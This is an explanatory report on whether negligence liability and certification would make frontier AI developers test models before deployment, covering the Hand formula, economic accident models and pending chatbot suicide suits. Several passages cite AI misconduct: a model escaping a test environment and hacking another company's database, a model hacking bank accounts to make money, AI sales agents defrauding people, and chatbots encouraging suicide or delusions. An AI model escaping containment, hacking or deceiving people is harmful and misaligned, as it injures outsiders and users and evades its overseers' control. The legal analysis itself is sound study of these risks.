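# Certification and Liability for AI Developers: Do They Reduce Negligent Deployment?

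## What counts as negligent deployment, and how could liability or certification prevent it?

Liability and certification are two legal ways to get AI developers to test their systems properly before deploying them. Liability makes a developer pay for harm its system causes. In certification, an outside body examines a person, company or system and states in writing whether it meets a standard. Both tools are much older than AI, and people still dispute how well either would work on AI developers.

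The companies at issue are mainly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployment means putting a model to use, and a developer can do that in several ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access, which lets it monitor use, correct faults and cut off abusers. It can publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), after which anyone can copy and alter the model and nobody can recall it. It can admit a few trusted users first and the public later. Or it can use the model only inside the company, for instance to automate its own research. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that internal use can also injure outsiders, and mentions a case in which an internally deployed model got out of a frontier company and caused trouble elsewhere.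 How much testing is reasonable must depend partly on the form of deployment, since a developer that publishes a model can never repair every copy.

### The four elements of negligence

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages in court. Negligence is the tort of failing to take reasonable care, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the plaintiff, the person suing, must prove that duty, breach, causation and injury are each more likely than not.

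Duty is usually easy to establish. Courts mostly accept that everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, but they make exceptions, including one for harm that a third party inflicts.

A defendant breaches its duty by taking less than due care, the level of precaution at which a court would find no negligence. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry habit is no defense if the whole industry is lax. But the developer is not expected to have adopted cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Doctors and lawyers are held to a more lenient standard, customary care, and are liable only if they depart from an established practice of their profession. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better, because methods are changing fast and experts disagree. Under customary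 care, a developer that tests as little as its rivals do is mostly safe from suit, unless the practice is so bad that a jury can see it without an expert.

Causation has two parts. First, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, so a developer can argue that more testing would have missed the flaw anyway. Second, the connection between the carelessness and the injury must be close and foreseeable enough ("proximate cause"). A developer has a fair argument on this second part if someone else retrained the model until it behaved quite differently. Choi gives much less weight to the argument that the model's own unpredictability broke the chain of causation.

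Finally, there must be damage of a kind the law recognises, typically bodily injury or harm to property. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss or for distress without physical injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. Likewise, a developer that launches a system recklessly but causes no such damage has not committed the tort. "Negligent deployment" can therefore mean the tort itself or, more broadly, deploying with less than due care, whether or not anyone is harmed. Prevention has to address the broader sense, because nobody knows at release which careless launches will cause harm.

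In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe three hypothetical cases in which they find liability plausible. In the first, researchers testing an unreleased model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user asks a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a developer does not check carefully for misuse, and a criminal uses the system to build a worm that he could not have built without it.

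### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define "reasonable care" precisely comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew working in a crowded New York harbour readjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a pier, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours before the accident. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

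Was the barge's owner careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand meant the algebra as an aid to thought and put no figures into it. He noted that a storm or a busy harbour raises the danger, and that the attendant must be free to go ashore at times. But the court held that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many judges follow, now lists the considerations in Hand's algebra as the "primary factors" in reasonable care. H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, reproduces the passage.

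To apply the formula, one has to identify a specific precaution that the defendant did not take. *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, calls this the "shoulda done". *B* is the burden of that precaution alone, so *P* × *L* must be the harm that it would have prevented.

Suppose a developer is ready to launch a model, but its safety team wants six more weeks of testing, which would cost $30 million in wages, computing and lost sales. The team thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would lead to $4 billion of damage to other people's computer systems. The extra testing would have a 75% chance of finding and fixing such a flaw, which would reduce the risk to 0.5%. The expected harm avoided is (0.02 − 0.005) × $4 billion, or $60 million. That is twice the cost of testing, so launching now would fall short of due care. A further six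 weeks at the same cost would halve the remaining risk to 0.25%, but this would avoid only another $10 million of expected harm, so the developer may reasonably refuse.

With these costs, the case depends on whether the chance of a flaw was above or below 1%. Nobody can reliably tell 2% from half a percent before the testing, and after a disaster jurors may find it hard to believe the chance was ever small.

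It is also unclear whether *B* should include costs to people other than the developer. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver for whom slowing down costs $50 and spares pedestrians $500 of expected injury. Under the usual formula, failing to slow down is negligent. But the passengers are medical workers whose late arrival costs patients $480, so slowing down does more harm than good. Delaying an AI model can have similar costs if people outside the company would have benefited from having it sooner. If those costs were $35 million in the earlier example, the six-week delay would cost more than it saved. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because it can count such outside benefits. On Perry's reading, the traditional test excludes them, so courts would have to widen it first.

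### Why a developer might launch anyway

The developer may not do the testing unprompted, even if it is worth twice what it costs, because the developer would pay the $30 million itself while other people would bear most of the $60 million. Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI have limited reason to install adequate safeguards against diffuse harms to society, such as damage to political institutions, because they do not bear those harms themselves.

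Customers could in principle push developers to test their models well by paying more for well-tested ones, but only if they can tell which models those are. A buyer who tries a chatbot for an afternoon can judge its fluency and price, but not how thoroughly it was tested. *Having our cake and eating it too*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, lists such information gaps among the factors that weaken the ordinary incentives to make safe products.

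Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer, because each fears that the others will not wait. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and OpenAI has written that many believe companies cannot risk holding back when others might beat them to market. Part of the $30 million in the example is sales that would go to competitors. Those sales are a loss to the developer but not, or not entirely, to society, so the developer's private cost of delay overstates the cost to society.

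These arguments concern incentives and do not measure how much testing developers skip. Reputation also gives developers a reason to test, and van der Merwe and colleagues observed in 2024 that several companies had voluntarily begun testing for dangerous capabilities. They worried about the companies that would do less, and about the effect on everybody else. A 2025 piece on the Oxford Law Blogs argues that frontier firms do underinvest in safety, because they are racing each other, regulation is slow, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

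### Three rules of liability

Under a negligence rule, the developer in the example pays for the damage if it launched at once and the flaw caused a disaster. If it tested for six weeks, which left a risk of half a percent, and the disaster still happened, it owes nothing and the victims bear the loss.

Strict liability makes the developer pay in both cases, however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour is liable no matter how well he built the fence. American courts apply the rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts seldom recognise new activities as abnormally dangerous and typically do not hold makers strictly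 liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession.

Products liability makes sellers answer for harm from defective products. It is only partly strict, though lawyers often describe it as strict. For design defects, the Restatement of 1998 adopted a test that weighs risk against utility, which Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes is closer to negligence. The test differs from negligence mainly in its focus on whether the model was defective when it went on sale, so the six weeks of missing tests would matter chiefly as evidence of a defect. The rule also applies only to products that are sold. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in American law, and the rule would not cover a model that never leaves the company.

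### Certificates and licences

ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that something meets specific requirements. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify.) Certification differs from testing, in which a laboratory measures some characteristic. A certifier compares the result with a requirement, so the requirement must already be written down.

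A licence is permission that the law requires before the work or release can go ahead. For occupations, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes licences from certifications by who issues them. Governments issue licences, which give legal authority to work, while private bodies issue certifications, which on their own do not. In 2018, about 21.8% of employed Americans held a licence, and 2.3% held a certification but no licence. Yet 60% of those with only a certification said their job required it. An employer, a big customer or an insurer can make a private certification compulsory in practice.

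IAF's *What is certification* (2021) quotes an international definition under which certifiers may attest to "products, processes, systems or persons". For AI, these would be people, companies' procedures, and models. A certified safety engineer has shown competence, perhaps in an examination, but her managers may still overrule her. Certifying a company's procedures is already common in information security, under the standard ISO/IEC 27001, but the procedures may be too weak even if the company follows them faithfully. A certificate for the model itself bears most directly on the decision to release it. However, Ramakrishnan points out that a little further training, or extra software around the model, can markedly raise its abilities, and that the best ways of drawing out dangerous abilities may be discovered only after release.

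### What each would need in order to change the decision

Liability applies after harm has happened, so it influences a launch only through what the developer expects to pay. For it to deter a negligent launch, several conditions must hold. Victims must find out that an AI system was involved, and which one; van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that someone whose bank login was stolen would ever learn this. Victims must also think a lawsuit worth the trouble and prove all four elements, and the company must have enough money to pay. Whoever sets the launch date must foresee all this years before any judgment, and care about it. In the example, launching at once carries expected harm of $80 million (2% of $4 billion). If the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of that, or $20 million, it launches at once, because testing costs $30 million. The next section formalizes this reasoning.

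Even a firm that expects to pay in full for the harm it causes may misjudge its own risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to deploy are those that most overestimate their models' safety.

Certification requires competence, procedures or tests before release, so it can work before anyone is hurt. It can delay a launch only if the developer needs the certificate, either because the law forbids release without it or because customers and insurers insist on it. The certifier needs access to the model and no stake in approving it. Most importantly, the standard must require tests that would catch the flaw. In the example, a certifier who demands twelve weeks wastes $30 million to prevent $10 million of harm, and one who accepts a questionnaire prevents none. Certifiers therefore need much the same knowledge as a court, but earlier.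 That knowledge may not exist yet. Choi cites the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which concedes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

Regulation acts before harm occurs, while liability acts after it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between them on four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for the harm in full, how likely they are to avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know the most about the risk, which favours liability, but the largest harms could exceed their assets and many victims would never sue, which favours regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that using both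 is generally better than relying on either alone. Shavell had binding regulation in mind, so this result applies more readily to licences than to certificates a developer can ignore.

Certification standards can also help courts decide liability. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, complains that judges and juries without expertise set the standard of care only after an injury, when the field has moved on. Fathom has an interest in making this argument, but written standards would give juries a firmer basis for their decisions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in this way, because American courts measure negligence against reasonable practice, not merely common practice. In Choi's view, compliance with a good standard would be persuasive evidence of care but would not guarantee that a developer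 wins. A developer that skipped a test the standard called for would have to justify the omission to a jury.

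## When does the threat of damages make a developer test more?

A developer that cares only about its own costs will test if testing reduces the damages it expects to pay by more than the cost of testing. To work out when that happens, economists use a simple model of accidents that the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell has set out in several works.

### The accident model

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, imagines an injurer that can spend an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *H* to other people. Society bears both the spending and the expected harm, so the best level of care, written *x\**, is the one that minimises

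*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*.

This amounts to applying the Hand formula one precaution at a time, and *x\** usually leaves some risk.

The injurer minimises its own costs, which are *x* plus the damages it expects to pay. With no liability, it takes no care. Under strict liability, it pays *H* after every accident, so its expected costs are *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. This is the same sum society wants to minimise, so the injurer chooses *x\**.

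Under negligence, an injurer that meets the court's level of due care owes nothing. Suppose the court sets that level correctly, at *x\**. Spending more than *x\** would waste money, since the injurer already escapes liability. If it spent less, it would have to pay for its accidents, and its costs would again be *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. That sum is never lower than *x\** + *p*(*x\**)*H*, which is more than *x\** alone, so complying is cheaper.

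The two rules therefore produce the same level of care, but a court needs more information to apply negligence. Besides measuring the harm, which is all strict liability requires, it must find out what the defendant did, what better precautions would have cost and how much they would have reduced the risk.

In this basic model nobody is ever negligent, because complying always costs less. Real courts do find defendants negligent, so some of the model's assumptions must fail in practice. Shavell initially assumes that injurers know the risks and can pay damages, that victims always recover their losses, and that courts make no mistakes. Injurers are also risk-neutral in the model, so they treat a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to a certain payment of $10,000.

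### A release that could do $2 billion of harm

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release, and a flaw in it could cause $2 billion of harm to outsiders. The developer can release the model as it is or pay for one of two testing programmes.

| Extra testing | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $100m | $100m |
| $20m | 2% | $40m | $60m |
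| $80m | 1% | $20m | $100m |

The $20 million programme prevents $60 million of expected harm. The larger programme costs another $60 million and prevents only $20 million more. Society does best with $20 million of testing, even though a 2% chance of disaster remains.

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would agree. Under strict liability, its costs would be the figures in the last column. Under negligence, with due care set at $20 million of testing, it would expect to pay $100 million if it skipped the testing and $20 million if it tested.

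### When victims recover only part of the harm

Now suppose that victims recover only 30% of the harm, because some never learn which system injured them and others never sue. (A risk-neutral developer does not mind whether it has a 30% chance of paying everything or is certain to pay 30%.)

Under strict liability, skipping the testing now costs the developer $30 million. Testing costs it $32 million, including $20 million for the testing itself and $12 million in expected damages, so it skips the testing. Under an accurate negligence rule, skipping the testing also costs $30 million, but the developer tests because testing costs only $20 million when a careful developer owes no damages.

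Under strict liability, testing saves the developer 30% of the harm it prevents, which is $18 million. Under negligence, a developer that tests also avoids paying for the disasters that happen despite the testing, so it saves the full $30 million. In this example, strict liability leads the developer to test only if victims recover more than a third of the harm, while an accurate negligence rule does so if they recover more than a fifth.

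But that advantage depends on how courts treat causation. The careless injurer in Shavell's model pays for every accident, including those that due care would not have prevented. Real plaintiffs must also prove causation, and testing would have prevented only three in five of the disasters in the example. If courts could identify those disasters and made the developer pay only for them, the developer would face $18 million in expected damages for skipping the testing, and would still skip it. If courts cannot identify them, a three-in-five chance might satisfy the "more likely than not" standard every time, and the developer would face the full $30 million.

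The usual economic remedy for under-enforcement is to raise the damages. If courts hold an injurer liable with probability *q*, Shavell's economics dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008) recommends damages of (1/*q*)*H*, so that the expected payment again equals the harm, *H*. With *q* at 30%, a developer held liable for a $2 billion disaster would owe about $6.7 billion. Either rule would then make it test, provided it could pay that much. Someone would also have to estimate *q*, which is hard when the missing cases are the ones that nobody traced to the developer.

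Higher damages do not help when no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Shavell describes a harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends one percent of the harm's value on care. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, no victim sues and the injurer takes no care. A credible threat of a lawsuit would make the injurer take care, and then nobody would need to sue. Many harms from AI could be of this kind, with small losses spread over many people, unless victims can combine their claims. Shavell also reports estimates that lawsuits in general involve a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive.

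A developer's optimism has the same effect as under-enforcement. Suppose a developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes, but thinks its risks are only 30% of their true size, or 1.5% without testing and 0.6% with it. Under strict liability, it would again expect total costs of $30 million without testing and $32 million with it, so it would skip the testing.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that liability suits AI because it works even when people disagree sharply about the dangers. Weil expects it to induce developers to invest in safety, for instance by testing and red-teaming models (deliberately attacking them to find flaws) before release, and perhaps before broad use inside the company. Under liability, legislators don't have to agree on the size of the risk. But the developer must still estimate it before release, and a developer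 that sincerely believes its model is harmless has little reason to fear damages.

### When courts make mistakes

The example so far assumed that courts could tell a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose instead that they find fault in 80% of cases where the developer skipped the testing and in 50% of cases where it tested properly. Victims still recover 30% of the harm when the developer is at fault. Skipping the testing now costs the developer 80% of $30 million, or $24 million. Testing costs $20 million plus half of $12 million, or $26 million, so the developer again skips it.

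The developer would test if victims recovered more than a third of the harm instead of 30%. It would also test if recovery stayed at 30% but courts wrongly found fault in 30% of cases against careful developers instead of 50%, which would lower the cost of testing to $23.6 million. A clear standard can therefore matter as much as the size of the damages. But the developer decides based on what it expects at the time of release, so a standard that courts apply consistently does little good if developers cannot predict it.

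Economists more often worry that court error causes too much care. Shavell gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100. With no care its probability is 15%. Moderate care costs 3 and reduces the probability to 10%, while high care costs 5 and reduces it to 9%. Moderate care is best for society, at a total expected cost of 13. But suppose a court has a 33% chance of misjudging the defendant's care by one level in a given direction and a 5% chance of misjudging it by two. The injurer's expected costs are then 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care, so it chooses high care and spends an extra 2 to reduce expected harm by 1. Doctors behave in the same way when they order superfluous tests because the results are easy to show a court.

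Shavell adds that uncertainty does not always lead to excessive care, because the result depends on how much victims recover. If they recovered only 30% of their losses in the same example, the injurer's costs would be about 2.8 with no care, 4.0 with moderate care and 5.1 with high care, so it would take no care. Under an uncertain standard, then, a developer may test too much if it expects to pay for all the harm, and may not test at all if it expects to pay for only a fraction of it.

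Court error can also make developers spend money on the wrong things. If recovery is full and courts' findings are wrong half the time, the careful developer in the $2 billion example still expects to pay $20 million in damages. It would be willing to spend $10 million on records that convinced courts it had been careful, even if the records made the model no safer.

Developers can sometimes predict that courts will set the standard too high or too low. If it is too low, they do only what it requires. If courts demanded the $80 million programme, a developer that expected to pay damages in full would ignore the standard, do $20 million of testing and accept liability for any disaster, because testing and expected damages would together cost it $60 million. A standard this high turns negligence into strict liability. If the same developer expected to pay only 30% of the damages, it would do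 no testing.

### What courts leave out

A negligence rule encourages only the precautions that courts examine. Shavell's example is checking the rear-view mirror. Frequent checks prevent accidents, but no court can discover how often a driver usually makes them. Under strict liability, the driver has a reason to check anyway, because fewer accidents mean paying less in damages.

Courts have a harder time judging whether a firm was negligent in not researching a safer design, because they must estimate what the research would have cost and how likely it was to succeed, given what the firm knew at the time. Shavell mentions a drug company that could have developed a substitute without a bad side effect. If the company believes that courts will never learn of this opportunity, it may not pursue it. Starting the research could even create evidence that the opportunity existed.

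Weil expects negligence cases against AI companies to be similarly narrow. Courts would ask whether the company used well-established safety practices and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended), but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those abilities at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. If Weil is right, negligence law could make developers run the standard tests but do little to make them invent better ones.

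Courts also rarely ask how much of an activity a defendant should undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules on this point, leaving aside legal costs and risk aversion. A driver's level of care is how carefully he drives, and his level of activity is how many miles he drives. Even when the injurer takes due care, each further instance of a risky activity costs society *x\** + *p*(*x\**)*H*, which is the cost of that care plus the expected harm. The injurer pays all of this under strict liability but only *x\** under negligence, so under negligence it undertakes too much of the activity.

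In the AI example, suppose the release is worth $50 million to the developer and its customers, before the cost of testing. Even with the best amount of testing, releasing the model costs society $60 million, so it would be better not to release it. Under strict liability with full recovery, the developer would not release it. Under an accurate negligence rule, it would spend $20 million on testing, release the model and gain $30 million, without being liable for the remaining harm. The developer would have tested as much as it should, but people disagree about whether the law should hold it responsible for that harm.

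### When one company builds on another's model

A frontier developer often sells access to its model to other companies, which adapt it and offer it to the public. This raises the question of which of these companies, including the developer, have a reason to test the model.

Even without liability, a developer has some reason to protect customers who understand the risks. Shavell describes a product that costs 10 to make and, without care, does expected harm of 9 to the buyer. Care costs the firm 2 and reduces the expected harm to 3. An informed buyer adds the expected harm to the price, so a careless firm that charges 10 has a true price of 19, while a careful firm that charges 12 has a true price of 15 and wins the customer. This works best with commercial customers, who Shavell thinks are often better informed than ordinary consumers because they buy repeatedly and in quantity. Weil argues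 that strangers need the protection of liability most, because they do not buy the product and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this kind of reasoning to an AI supply chain in which one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider is not liable and its own reputation does not suffer, but it can charge more for a safer AI model.

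The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee, after which the firms decide whether to do further safety training of their own. Finally, they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b*/*N*ᵝ,

where *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind its version of the model. As *N* grows, accidents become rarer and the cost falls towards *a*. The provider's data helps every firm, but a firm's own data fits its own task better. Each firm has a target for *N*, and makes up whatever part of it the provider has not supplied.

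Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it pays for all of its safety training but, after bargaining, receives only part of the gain. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they bargain separately and so do not pay for it. These comparisons do not show how much safety society needs. Tsoy compares investment with the levels that would maximise the industry's profit and a measure of market welfare that adds the benefit to consumers. Neither measure directly counts the harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix adds it.

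In another appendix, Tsoy finds that making the provider liable doesn't change investment in safety if the law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider. The provider raises its access fees to match, and everyone's profits stay the same. If the law adds new liability, avoiding accidents becomes more valuable, which encourages investment, but the whole business becomes less profitable, which discourages it. The encouragement is stronger if safety training can prevent most of the accidents in question.

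This suggests that the total amount of liability matters more than which company has to pay. But the result depends on the two companies being able to bargain. In this version of the model, they negotiate the firm's safety spending along with the fee, so the provider can insist that the firm take some care. That is a strong assumption for a provider with thousands of small customers, and it fails when someone downloads published weights without signing anything.

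Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks, such as a flaw that might cause a single $2 billion disaster. It covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as a developer adds training data. For catastrophic risks, there may be no steady run of small accidents that would damage a firm's reputation and from which it could learn what more safety would be worth.

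In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more worrying result with a different model. A "generalist" company builds a general-purpose system and brings it to some level of safety. A "specialist" company then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer still. Greater safety brings in more revenue, which the two companies share in proportions agreed at the start. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

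In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of its contribution. If they share the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the generalist can contribute nothing, because it knows the specialist will do all the work to comply. The specialist barely breaks even, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. A weaker minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this type of game, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that lowers safety if it applies only to the specialist and both companies receive a share of the revenue.

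Minimums for both companies can instead raise both safety and profits. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, which is more than it earned without regulation. An informal promise would not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed. The regulation works as a commitment device that lets each company count on the other's contribution. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

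In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum for downstream firms never reduces anyone's investment in safety, though a very strict one may make them stop using the AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' generalist knows its share of the revenue before it decides how much to invest, so it can cut back on safety and keep its share. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates, so firms will pay less for a model that leaves them more work.

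Both papers are theoretical, and they model regulatory minimums rather than standards of due care. But a lax negligence standard that applied only to the companies deploying AI products could create the temptation that Laufer and colleagues describe. A frontier developer that had already set its prices could leave the testing to its customers, who would do only as much as the courts required.

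## What can AI developers be held liable for today?

People in the United States who seek compensation for harm from an AI model must rely mostly on state tort law. Judges developed most of that law case by case before frontier models existed, so lawyers in AI cases argue from precedents in other areas, such as cases about tugboats, auditors and anthrax. Negligence is the main rule, and some courts have begun to apply products liability as well. The European Union has a newer law that expressly covers software.

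### Which decisions negligence law covers

A developer's general duty to take reasonable care does not depend on selling anything, so it can apply before a model is released, even if the model never reaches the public. Ramakrishnan uses hypothetical cases to show how far this duty extends.

Suppose a developer stores a model's weights carelessly, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people. Courts often impose a duty of care if the defendant failed to guard something dangerous and the harm was severe and easy to foresee, though they sometimes refuse because a criminal caused the harm. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a holder of anthrax must guard against its theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would also cover a developer that gave a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security.

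The duty applies in principle to a developer that publishes model weights for free. If a teenager downloads the model and its replies persuade her to hurt herself, she can argue that the developer should have tested the model for such behaviour.

The duty also covers internal use. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model endorses a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. In the real case mentioned in the first section, an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face.

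The duty is least certain when somebody misuses a model that the developer released deliberately. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, and a developer could ask for similar treatment. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to exempt developers from all liability for misuse, but leaves open how much they should bear. OpenAI is already litigating a version of this question in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

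### Harms that the duty leaves out

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money or peace of mind. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence, because the two had no contract or other special relationship. Courts still generally follow this rule.

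Ramakrishnan points out that orthodox doctrine would also protect a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauded a customer. Under that doctrine, the developer is like a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and says plausible things about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, however foreseeable the loss was. The doctrine treats the parrot and the AI agent alike, though most people would see a large difference between them.

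Emotional harm is similar. A person can recover for negligently inflicted distress only in narrow circumstances, such as seeing a close relative killed or being in immediate physical danger. If a chatbot's sexualised conversations with a child cause severe distress but no physical injury, the child probably has no negligence claim. In Ramakrishnan's view, tort law also doesn't help a company when a model repeatedly enters its database without damaging anything, even if the company has to spend a lot on investigating the intrusion and protecting itself.

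These gaps affect what developers have reason to test for. The threat of a negligence suit gives a developer some reason to test whether its model encourages suicide, but much less reason to test whether it commits fraud, even though fraud may be the more common harm from a commercial agent.

Courts could close the gaps by recognising a general duty not to cause financial loss or distress, but this would cover too much. OpenAI might then have owed damages to users who had become attached to GPT-4o and grieved when it was withdrawn. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. The fraud victim could then sue a careless developer, such as one that had not tested the agent for deceptive behaviour, but the grieving users could not.

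Ramakrishnan gives several reasons why judges could adopt this duty without legislation. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result. Developers also make the agent that does the wrong, which ties them to it more closely than an employer is tied to an employee. And New York's highest court has already relaxed the rule on financial loss in a comparable case, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). It let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who had cheated them, because they alleged that the bank knew or should have known about warning signs in his past behaviour. AI developers have had some warning too, since they have seen models deceive people in tests. But the duty is still a proposal, so a developer deciding what to test today cannot assume that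 courts will accept it.

### The chatbot suits

The best-known cases so far concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claims for negligence and products liability. The judge also declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

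At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim based on them. The judge therefore did not find that the chatbot caused the death or that the company was careless. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. No jury decided the facts, and the ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

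*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns testing more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, and that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google, compressing months of planned safety testing into one week. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness and had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

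Other families and users have brought similar suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a court motion's breakdown of eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered *Raine* and about a dozen other cases to be coordinated for pretrial work in one court. (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.) The order also paused the cases until they had a trial judge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. Both judges'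 decisions were procedural and did not assess the allegations.

In one coordinated case, the victim was not the person using ChatGPT, as far as the suit describes. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the suits, ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's own estate is suing separately. OpenAI tried and failed to have a family suit over the killings dismissed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Because her son chose the chatbot, Adams was the kind of third party who, in Weil's view, most needs the protection of liability.

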